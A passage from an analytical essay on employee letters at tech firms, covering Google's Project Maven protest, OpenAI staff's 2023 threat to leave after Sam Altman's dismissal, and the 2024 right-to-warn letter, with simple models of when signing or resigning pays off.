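| Within 24 hours | About 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Day after the all-hands meeting | About 2,500 | 2.9% |
| 4 April | 3,100 | 3.6% |
| Mid-May | Nearly 4,000 | 4.7% |
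| Final count | Nearly 5,000 | 5.9% |

Alphabet owns companies besides Google, so the share of Google employees who signed was somewhat higher. That may explain Newser's higher estimate for early April. By any of these figures, more than nine in ten employees did not sign.

Google told Kowitt that its activists were a small but vocal group whose views did not represent those of employees at large. Some who didn't sign certainly supported the contract, but others may have agreed with the letter and kept quiet, or never opened it. In the company's annual survey for 2018, 74% of respondents said they had confidence in Pichai and his managers, down 18 percentage points in a year. The share who did not express confidence, about a quarter, was several times the share who had signed. But there was also a row that year over a censored search engine for China and a walkout over sexual harassment,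 so Maven can explain only part of the fall.

Kim recalled that executives at the special meetings invited unpopular opinions, evidently hoping that somebody would defend the contract, and that nobody did. Kim was an organiser, however, and someone who attended Google's debates on Maven told Gizmodo that they had featured speakers on both sides. Still, no large group of employees seems to have campaigned to keep the contract. That matters more than the raw percentage, because Pichai was not bound by a majority vote and employees who were indifferent to Maven would not object if he dropped it. A minority that cares a great deal can therefore prevail over a majority that doesn't, if it can make the contract more trouble than it is worth.

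### Why Google gave way

By mid-May, about a dozen employees were resigning, but Gizmodo reported that the pressure appeared to have had little effect on Google, which was still defending its work on Project Maven. Kim said that some of the campaigners were becoming demoralised.

But outside support was growing. In April, the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of industry activists, launched a petition that employees of Amazon, IBM and Microsoft signed. In May, three academics published a letter through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to support the Google campaign. By the end of the month, according to The Intercept, more than 700 academics had signed it, including Terry Winograd, who had supervised the doctoral work of Google's co-founder Larry Page. On 31 May, The Intercept published the leaked emails about the contract's expected growth. The next morning, Greene told the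 cloud division that Google would let the contract run out in March 2019. "There will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

Greene also said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). This is the most direct evidence of Google's reasons, although it comes from three people at the meeting rather than from a recording. "Backlash" could mean staff anger, press coverage or both.

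An email that Greene, a division head, sent to her staff a week later shows how much executives feared the press. She said she had not corrected the wrong $9 million figure earlier because the correction would have leaked and started "another 'press cycle'".

Yet Li had warned of damaging coverage in September 2017, and Google had gone ahead. It was evidently willing to accept a single embarrassing story. In spring 2018 the stories kept coming, largely because employees kept supplying them. Someone leaked the letter to the New York Times, and others leaked internal documents. The leaks and the letter made each other more effective. The leaks brought the letter to the press, and its signature count showed reporters that thousands of people inside the company objected, which an anonymous complaint could not have done. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance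 Guide*, searched US newspapers for protests and other actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. Among 153 actions, the most common kinds were anonymous leaks and passive internal protests, such as petitions, with 33 of each.

Fear of losing scarce AI specialists is harder to document. The signers tried to provoke it, warning that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", according to Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*. A few employees refused to interview job candidates, and one who resigned told Gizmodo they could no longer in good faith recommend working at Google. The academics' letter could have hurt recruitment too, since Google hires from their departments. Kim believed the letter put great pressure on Li, who was also a professor at Stanford.

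Pichai's explanation partly supports this idea. In October 2018, an interviewer asked whether employees had influenced Google's decision not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Business Insider's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says employee protests against the company's work* (2018) reports that Pichai called their views "an important input" but said that Google did not hold referendums, and that the debate among AI researchers had also mattered. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Finally Opens Up About That Censored Search Service* (Meyer, 2018) interpreted his answer as covering Maven too. Pichai had good reason to play down the petition, because admitting that it had worked would have encouraged the next one. But if he was listening mainly to AI researchers, a few hundred signatures from them would have influenced him more than thousands from elsewhere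 in the company. No published breakdown shows how many of the signers worked on AI.

An earlier dispute in the cloud division suggests that scarce skills can't be the whole explanation. Nine engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's data on separate machines and that Google needed for sensitive military contracts. The technology was not especially difficult, and Bloomberg noted that Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. But Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, told the nine that he would postpone it, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Another said that the group only managed to reduce its scope. The nine were influential, and colleagues who shared their views treated them as heroes, so overruling them might have caused more trouble than the feature was worth. Current and former employees told Bloomberg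 that this refusal helped set off the larger protests.

The resignations made almost no difference to Google's capacity to do the work. Alphabet's headcount rose by 4,940 in the first quarter of 2018. Excluding the 2,000 or so who joined through a single deal, that is more than 30 people a day, enough to replace a dozen leavers in less than half a day. But an employee gives up far more by resigning than by signing a letter, and the departures showed that at least some of the signers meant what they said. Gizmodo described them as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Many of the leavers wrote about their reasons, and colleagues collected their accounts in an internal document. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who quit, told Kowitt that her work would have enabled later stages of Maven. Executives could not know how many others in similar positions would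 follow.

Whether the contract was too small to fight over depends on which figure one uses. Black's email put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months. Divided among 4,000 signers, that is $3,750 each. If the dispute cost Google more than that per signer in lost working time, failed recruitment and executives' attention, the contract lost money even if all the revenue was profit. However, Black also expected spending on the programme to grow to $250 million a year, which The Intercept took to be revenue for Google. If so, the dispute would have had to cost Google $62,500 per signer every year to offset that revenue.

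Google could easily afford to lose the existing Maven contract, but executives had seen it as a way into a much bigger business. Black described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's wider move to the cloud, and she called the faster security clearance that came with it "priceless". Because the contract was due to expire, Google could drop Maven without breaking an agreement with the Pentagon and alarming its other government customers.

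The evidence that managers were divided is weaker. Black thought publicity might help Google and Li feared it, but in the published emails they disagreed about how to present the contract, not whether to have it. Hölzle was willing to delay a feature that Greene's sales strategy needed. Kowitt reports that several senior engineers had raised concerns before most of the company knew about Maven. None of this shows a faction of executives trying to end the contract, but it does suggest that some of the opposition came from people executives were used to listening to.

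The best-supported of these explanations is bad press, which employees kept going. The existing contract was also modest in size, which made it easier to give up. Concern about AI talent probably added to the pressure. The letter contributed mainly by bringing the objectors together and giving reporters a number to print. Whether that number was 3,000 or 5,000 probably made little difference to the outcome. A letter with 50 names would probably have been easier to ignore, but beyond some point the press coverage, the academics and the resignations seem to have added more pressure than further signatures did.

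### What the signers won

Google met neither demand in full. On the first, it promised not to renew the contract but refused to cancel it, which left another nine months of work on Maven. Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that "Google Cloud honors its contracts."

Google answered the second demand with a set of AI Principles, which Pichai published on 7 June 2018. In them, the company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", or for purposes that break widely accepted principles of human rights. It also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

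The signers had asked for a much broader policy than the weapons clause. "Warfare technology" could include almost anything that helps an army fight, whereas the clause covers technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Google had always maintained that Maven only flagged images for humans to review. By that account, the new rule might not have excluded Maven, and Google's promise to leave the project was a separate decision. The signers also wanted the policy to apply to Google's contractors, whom the weapons clause does not mention. Castelino thought it unclear whether the principles could stop the company from taking on similar work.

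Even so, the organisers had reason to celebrate, because Google had publicly given up work it had spent months defending and had set written limits that employees could cite in later disputes. Kim called the announcement a "huge concession" but wanted Google to cancel the contract at once and admit that it had been a mistake.

### Maven without Google

The Pentagon kept the project going. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, wrote that another technology company would take over the work and use Google's ordinary cloud-computing service for some of it. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. So Google stopped supplying its AI to Maven but still supplied some of the computing power. Later that month, The Intercept (2019) reported a link between Maven and Anduril Industries, a defence start-up.

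By 2026, the main system called Maven was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it an official "program of record" to give it stable funding, according to a 9 March memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026). Every US combatant command already used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) described it as the primary AI operating system of the US military, which had just carried out thousands of strikes on Iran.

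During the campaign, organisers often heard that if Google didn't build the technology, someone else would. That turned out to be right about Maven. Kim answered that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others to refuse, which makes replacements harder to find. Google's own refusal did not last. It removed the weapons pledge from its public principles in February 2025 and agreed the following year to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

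## The OpenAI staff letter and the joint threat to leave

In November 2023, all but 23 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave together. OpenAI could not have replaced them as easily as Google could replace the dozen people who resigned over Maven.

### From the dismissal to the return

The board told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, on the evening of 16 November that it was about to dismiss Sam Altman and wanted her to stand in for him. It told Altman at noon the next day, San Francisco time, and immediately published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat the same day and resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had also quit by that night, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more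 than 200 documents from a later lawsuit. In one of them, an email from that weekend, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. Employees had therefore made the threat privately before it was published.

Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating for their jobs. The talks failed on Sunday night, when the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Around midnight in San Francisco, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group.

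The letter became public on Monday morning. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join" the new Microsoft subsidiary, and that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". According to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), they would leave "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

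The letter had 505 signatures when it came out, about 650 by late morning Eastern time, more than 700 by the afternoon and 747 by the end of the day. Engadget recorded the figure of 700 before noon in San Francisco. Participation rose from 66% to 84%, then 91% and finally 97%, based on a later workforce figure of 770 rather than the 700 given in some early reports.

The first 505 people must have signed very quickly. The letter mentions the "newly announced" Microsoft subsidiary, so the organisers can hardly have finished it before midnight, and by 7.45 a.m. San Francisco time Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) were already reporting on one of its signers in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. Many employees had probably decided over the weekend and did not need to see how many others had signed.

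Employees may not have written the letter alone. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) understood that one of OpenAI's venture-capital investors had helped draft it. Other accounts credit longtime employees with large equity stakes. Both could be right, since the investors and these employees stood to lose money in the same way.

The two sides bargained through Tuesday. That night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board.

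### Sutskever changes sides

Four directors had voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Toner testified that the decision began with concerns Sutskever confided to her, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien's (2026) report on the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever had also written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". On Monday he publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal and signed a letter that called for his own removal from the board.

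Ilya Sutskever's signature did not give the staff control of the board, because the other three directors still had a majority. Shontell identified D'Angelo as the next most likely to change his mind, which would have split the board two to two.

Sutskever's signature mattered more for what employees could infer from it. The board had barely explained why it fired Altman, and some staff may have wondered whether the directors had discovered something alarming. Sutskever was the director best placed to know, and he was now asking for Altman back. Murati also signed, although Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots in his memo had come from her.

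Sutskever's signature showed only that he wanted the letter's demands met, not that he had withdrawn his criticisms. The Irish Times reported at the time that staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides. In court in May 2026, he said he had signed to try to save the company from destruction. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he still defended his support for the dismissal, arguing that executives could not achieve much without correct information. He criticised the other directors for rushing, being inexperienced and taking poor legal advice.

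### Leaving because others will

Employees who like their jobs can still have good reason to leave if they expect their colleagues to go. Suppose that leaving a company is worth 60 to each employee and staying is worth 100 × (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of colleagues who leave. Staying is then worth 100 if no colleagues leave, but only 50 if half of them do.

If nobody else leaves, staying is worth 100 and leaving is worth 60, so everyone stays. If everyone else leaves, staying is worth nothing and leaving is still worth 60, so the last employee leaves too. When a fraction *f* of the other employees leave, staying is worth 100 × (1 − *f*). This equals 60 when *f* is 0.4, and leaving is better when *f* is higher.

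Every employee would rather stay at a fully staffed company, which is worth 100 to them, than take a new job worth 60. But if they all come to believe that more than 40% of their colleagues will leave, they will all leave, which makes the belief true. In a bank run, depositors likewise empty a sound bank because each expects the others to withdraw their money. Employees don't have to be certain that others will go before they leave. One who thinks it equally likely that everyone will leave and that nobody will should value staying at 50 on average, which is less than the 60 from a new job.

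Microsoft's offer improved what employees could get by leaving. Without it, each would have had to look for a job separately. If that was worth only 30, leaving would have made sense only once 70% of colleagues had gone. If the offer raised the value of leaving to 60, this threshold fell to 40%. The offer also let people keep their teams together. If moving with colleagues adds up to 20 points, so that leaving is worth 60 + 20*f*, the threshold falls further, to a third.

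The share sale made staying under the existing board less attractive. The investment firm Thrive Capital, possibly with others, had offered to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation. The offer was due to close in early December, and nobody had yet sent any money. Shontell thought the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. If losing the sale reduced the value of a fully staffed company by 30 points, staying would be worth 70 × (1 − *f*), and leaving would be better once 14% had gone. If the reduction were more than 40 points, employees would do better to leave even if nobody else did.

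However, Microsoft's promise to match OpenAI employees' pay was only verbal, and one employee doubted that Microsoft would make up for the equity they would lose, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. The last row of the table shows what happens if such doubts reduce the value of leaving to 40.

| Situation in the invented example | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Leaving is better once this share has left |
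|---|---|---|---|
| No offer from Microsoft | 100 × (1 − *f*) | 30 | 70% |
| Microsoft offers jobs | 100 × (1 − *f*) | 60 | 40% |
| Microsoft offers jobs, and the share sale is lost | 70 × (1 − *f*) | 60 | 14% |
| The same, but staff doubt Microsoft will replace their equity | 70 × (1 − *f*) | 40 | 43% |

Microsoft was more serious about hiring OpenAI's staff than some of them believed. According to GeekWire, Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to hire the whole team and match their pay and unvested equity. The threat to leave would have been stronger if the organisers had been able to publish that figure or a written guarantee.

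Signing the letter was much less risky than resigning. In the second row, someone who resigns alone gives up 100 for 60 and may not be able to go back. Someone who signs alone keeps the job and only annoys the board. If the directors give way, she keeps her colleagues and can sell her shares. If they refuse, she can still stay, because she has only said that she "may" resign, although a few lines later the letter says signers "will" take this step. Her signature also raises the number of departures everyone else expects, so hundreds of signatures can make leaving look sensible before any signer has left.

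### Was it a bluff?

Because employees gave up little by signing, the directors had some reason to doubt that the signers would leave. On Monday night, with 747 names on the letter, the board was still prepared to test whether employees would quit, according to a person who The Irish Times said had direct knowledge of the negotiations.

Later accounts from some staff supported the directors' doubts. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), another summary of the Business Insider report. Employees saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and many were relieved not to have to go there.

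But a threat can be credible even if those making it would hate to carry it out, as long as they would have reason to do so once the other side refused. In the invented example, everyone would prefer to stay at an intact company, but everyone would leave once enough others had. DailyAI also reports that employees were ready to act on the threat but hoped to end up at other AI start-ups. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes the heads of Microsoft and Salesforce competing for them, and Mustafa Suleyman of the start-up Inflection publicly invited them to "come run with us". The threat to leave OpenAI was therefore more believable than the threat to settle at Microsoft.

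The directors also had to consider the effect of a partial exit. With a tipping point of 40%, 308 departures, or 41% of the 747 signers, would make leaving the better choice for everyone else. With a tipping point of 14%, 110 would be enough. A director could therefore have believed that most of the signers were bluffing and still expected everyone to leave. The researchers who resigned on the Friday did so before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job, and their resignations were better evidence of willingness to leave than signatures were.

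The board still had a case for refusing. Toner testified that the dismissal resulted from a pattern of behaviour that "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than from any single event. She and McCauley said they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. Directors who thought they couldn't supervise their chief executive had good reason to refuse his staff's demand to reinstate him, since giving in would also make it hard for any later board to dismiss him. The letter also set no exact deadline, so each day without mass resignations would have made the threat look weaker and given Shear more time to win people over.

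The directors may also have feared the company's collapse less than an ordinary board would have, which would have weakened the staff's threat to leave. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business and was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. He said Toner replied with something to the effect that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

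Microsoft's offer weakened this position considerably. The work might have slowed if the staff had scattered, but if they had all moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building the same kind of systems outside the nonprofit board's control. The offer therefore made the threat easier to carry out and worse for directors whose main concern was safety.

Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, which would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and said the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks were very short.

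### Why almost everyone signed

When 97% of a company signs a letter, their reasons are hard to work out because hardly anyone is left to compare the signers with. Even Sutskever misjudged the staff. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a book on Altman in 2025, wrote that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer the dismissal. Sutskever denied that under oath, but said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

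The timing supports loyalty to Altman as a motive, because the employees Scott described had promised to follow Altman and Brockman before Microsoft made any public offer. On Monday, staff posted the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" across social media, and Altman answered many of them with heart emojis, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). But that line praises the staff rather than Altman. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

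Nearly everyone had money at risk. Sohail gives typical base salaries of $300,000 and up, with equity worth $2 million over four years. Some veterans had far more at stake. Microsoft's $25 billion averages about $32 million per employee, many times the typical package, so a small number of people must have held most of it. Recent hires had much less to lose, though $2 million was still a substantial sum.

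Equity did not determine how everyone acted. Siegler, citing a report in The Information, writes that the cost of paying OpenAI's staff for their equity rose from $25 billion to $29 billion if it included Sutskever's vested stake. This implies that Sutskever held something like $4 billion of equity when he voted to dismiss Altman, and he testified that he had not been worried about losing it that weekend. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team working on how to control future AI systems, never signed the letter. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his equity was worth close to a million dollars when he left in 2024.

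By Monday morning, even Aschenbrenner thought the board should probably resign because it had lost the employees' trust. His view is the best evidence that the unexplained dismissal turned people against the directors, whatever they thought of Altman. Fung reports in *505 OpenAI employees threaten to quit* that the letter accused the board of failing to support its claims about Altman and of "negotiating in bad faith". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had already told staff that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or safety. Nadella, who could call the directors directly, testified that he never got a clear explanation either.

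Aschenbrenner objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. It did ask for two independent lead directors, so presumably he wanted stronger guarantees.

Others signed to stop the company from falling apart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing the world for superhuman AI, testified at the 2026 trial. According to a report carried by SarkariForms, she told the jury that she had signed only because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The letter threatened a move to Microsoft, but she signed it hoping that nobody would have to go. Her reason was close to Sutskever's, and neither reason depended on admiration for Altman.

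Aschenbrenner also said he had held out "despite pressure" to sign, and Sohail reports that other employees felt it too. The letter listed its signers by name, including senior executives, so colleagues could check who was missing. Not signing became riskier as Altman's return became more likely. By the time 700 people had signed, signing was safer even for someone with no opinion, because the board could not punish every signer, but a reinstated Altman could identify the roughly 70 employees who had not signed.

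The blogger TheZvi notes in *OpenAI #8* that many of those who refused to sign had left within about six months. Aschenbrenner thought the two most senior were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, and both had left by the time of his interview. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner himself, telling staff he had leaked information. He disputes that, and says a lawyer questioned him beforehand about his loyalty and what he had been doing during the board crisis.

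If that is accurate, the company still cared months later about who had supported Altman. But the departures are weak evidence that it punished people for not signing. Employees who disliked where OpenAI was heading were less likely to sign and more likely to leave anyway. Many signers also left, including Sutskever in May 2024. Campbell testified that about half of her team left when the company closed it. Nobody has published a departure rate for the 747 signers, so it is impossible to say whether the 23 others left unusually often.

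The order of the signatures gives limited evidence of why employees signed. Two-thirds of the staff had signed by the time the letter became public. Pressure from colleagues grows as fewer people are left to sign, so it explains the last few dozen signatures better than the first 505. Some early signers may have been responding to their managers instead. Still, distrust of the board and fear for the company and their shares probably account for most of the signatures. Loyalty may explain who was ready to leave first.

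### What the letter added

According to Fortune (2023), investors led by Microsoft were already pushing for Altman's reinstatement and a new board. Venture-capital firms were looking into legal action, and Vinod Khosla, an early backer, publicly called on Shear to quit.

This pressure had not been enough over the weekend. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on the board, and on Sunday night the directors turned Altman down. By Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back. Microsoft's public offer of jobs and the staff letter both came in between, within hours of each other, so their effects cannot be separated by timing alone.

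The staff letter and Microsoft's job offer also depended on each other. An offer to hire 770 people threatens their employer only if they are willing to leave, and they are more willing to leave if they have jobs to go to. Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* treats both as important, according to the summary in Pedro Doria's wiki. In that summary, Microsoft's offer gave the staff a way out, and the letter was the turning point because the directors risked keeping legal control of a company with no staff.

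Microsoft already feared a mass exit from OpenAI before the staff letter, when employees were making their promises to Altman privately. By Saturday evening, its president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready to set up a subsidiary for Altman. Nadella testified that he had worried about employees leaving en masse and wanted to "hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In his deposition, he said that the worst outcome would have been for them to go to Microsoft's competitors.

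Executives had told the directors that the company would collapse, but those executives wanted Altman back and had reason to exaggerate. A letter with 747 signatures, one of them a director's, was much harder to dismiss. Without it, the board might have held out until employees began leaving in large numbers, and then given way after more damage had been done. The letter therefore probably sped up a result that Microsoft's offer had made likely. Its effect was smaller than the 97% signing rate suggests, but still large for a document that people signed in a day.

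The board could still bargain despite facing the loss of nearly its whole workforce, and the signers did not get everything they asked for. They had demanded that all four directors resign, but only three did. D'Angelo stayed and helped to choose what came next. Taylor joined the board, as the letter had suggested, but the third seat went to Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, rather than to Hurd. Altman returned as chief executive, at first without a board seat, and had to accept an investigation into the events behind his dismissal. When Smith warned him that his future would depend on Summers, whom Smith thought "mercurial", Altman replied that he would accept it because he wanted "to save this".

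Microsoft had more say than the staff over who the new directors would be. Altman and three Microsoft executives, including Nadella, discussed candidates by text message on the Tuesday. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Nadella later testified that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One was Diane Greene, who had defended Project Maven to Google's staff five years earlier. Nadella said the board could have ignored his advice, but neither candidate got a seat.

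## The right-to-warn letter and the value of a few names

In November 2023, 747 people at OpenAI signed a letter to get their chief executive back. Just over six months later, only eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, along with one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. OpenAI could have carried on without any of them, and most had already left. Any influence the letter had would have to come from what the signers had seen at work, their reputations and what they had risked to speak.

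Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names. Of those seven, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, still worked at either company. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were listed separately as endorsers. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) credits all three with foundational contributions to machine learning.

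### The agreement nobody could mention

The letter followed a scandal over the papers that OpenAI gave to departing staff. On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that these papers barred former employees from ever criticising the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Piper noted that confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley but that putting vested equity at risk is not.

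The ban on mentioning the agreement also meant that former employees who resented its terms could not say so or find out how many others felt the same. The contract hid them from each other, much as Kuran thought fear hid a regime's opponents.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, quit without signing. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After Piper's story appeared, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy.

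The next day, Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement, in which he wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Gizmodo reported that, within days, someone leaked documents to Vox showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat.

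On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to its former employees, promising not to cancel vested equity or enforce the ban on criticism. A spokesperson told CNBC (2024) that the company would drop the ban from its standard paperwork and release everyone from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had made the same promise in return. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

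Outsiders could not easily check this, because anyone still bound might not be free to say so. Former staff therefore began stating their own status publicly in an online discussion, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. One had left before earning any equity. Another had signed the agreement and had since received an informal email from OpenAI promising to release them. As more people declare that they are free to speak, the silence of the others becomes stronger evidence that they are not.

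### Four requests

OpenAI had abandoned most of its exit terms twelve days before the letter came out, but the signers wanted commitments from every advanced AI company. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists four. The first would stop companies from making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or from punishing critics by interfering with their vested pay. The second would give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Under the third, companies would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.

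In the fourth request, the signers asked for much more, a promise that companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. They accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but thought employees should be free to go public until then. A company worried about leaks could therefore remove much of the justification for them by granting the second request.

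But even a well-meaning company had reason to refuse the fourth principle. The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A manager may believe she has dealt with a concern when the employee who raised it believes she has suppressed it. If the employee's judgement settles the matter, the company has in effect let each employee decide when to publish its secrets.

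### What thirteen names can do

The signers wrote that AI companies had substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards. The signers revealed none of this information, so readers had to judge whether they were likely to know and whether they were sincere.

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere. If he thought he had a 90% chance of losing $2 million, he valued the freedom to speak at more than $1.8 million. Even if he thought the chance was only 25%, he valued it at more than $500,000. OpenAI's later promise to leave vested equity alone does not weaken this evidence, because he did not have that promise when he refused. But his willingness to risk the money shows only that he believed the danger was serious, and he could have been mistaken, as other people have been when they made large sacrifices for their beliefs.

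More eminent people had already warned about AI with less personal sacrifice. The signers of a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI included Ilya Sutskever, Microsoft's Kevin Scott and James Manyika, a vice president at Google, according to TIME. Executives could sign it without opposing their own companies, since it made no demands of any particular employer. Their signatures showed that senior people took the risk seriously, but not that they would give up anything because of it.

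Bengio, Hinton and Russell gave the right-to-warn letter some of the same standing. They could vouch that the risks were plausible, but not for what went on inside OpenAI. Their support may have mattered most to employees who feared that speaking out would make them look like cranks. It reduced that reputational risk without adding anyone to the list of signers.

Lohmann's point about predictable protesters suggests one weakness in the list, since few readers would be surprised that a researcher who had already quit over safety signed it. Signatures from current employees should have been the most persuasive, but four of those five were anonymous.

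### Lowering the cost of criticism

As a letter gains signatures, it meets more people's thresholds for signing. The right-to-warn requests would lower those thresholds, because critics with less to lose would need fewer others to sign with them.

Suppose again that an employer will dismiss five signers at random. An engineer who would accept a 1-in-15 chance of dismissal will sign only if the letter has at least 75 names. Now suppose the company guarantees that critics keep their vested equity, which reduces her loss from dismissal by 10%. She can then accept a 1-in-13.5 chance, so about 68 names are enough.

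More generally, let *k* be the number of signers the employer will dismiss, *L* an employee's loss if she is dismissed, and *b* what signing is worth to her. With *n* names on the letter, her expected loss is *Lk*/*n*, so she signs once *n* reaches *Lk*/*b*. If *L* falls, this threshold falls in proportion.

With this small change, the letter that stalled at 70 names in the invented firm of 1,000 would have reached 670, without anyone changing their mind about the contract. The next 200 employees were waiting for 75 signatures and would now need only 68, so they would sign and bring the count to 270. The following 400 would now need 225, so they would sign too. This assumes that fear of dismissal determines the thresholds. The guarantee would not persuade employees who hold back because they think the letter is pointless.

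OpenAI's old exit terms were a different kind of threat because they applied to every critic. If 500 former employees had broken them, all 500 could have lost their equity. Each could hope that the company wouldn't dare to punish so many people, but under the terms, adding signatures did not reduce the penalty. The first request would remove the penalty, which would help even someone who speaks alone.

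It is unsurprising that so few people signed the right-to-warn letter. The thirteen who did had to accept the existing risks of speaking out to ask for protections that later critics would benefit from without signing.

Some former staff spoke more freely afterwards. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees criticised the company in a court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, as Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". Under the old exit terms, a former employee could have lost vested equity for a remark like that. The brief fits the prediction that former staff will criticise a company more when they risk less money by doing so. But the lawsuit also gave the twelve an occasion to speak, and Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

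### Signing without a name

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, although the company had just promised not to take away vested equity. They could still lose their jobs, their chances of promotion and any unvested equity.

The six signers who stayed anonymous increased the risk to the seven who gave their names. If a company wanted to make an example of one person on the list, each named signer faced a 1-in-7 chance of being chosen, compared with 1 in 13 if everyone had been named. The anonymous signers also faced some risk. If managers could narrow the four at OpenAI down to 20 employees known to worry about safety, an accusation against any one of the 20 would have a one-in-five chance of being right.

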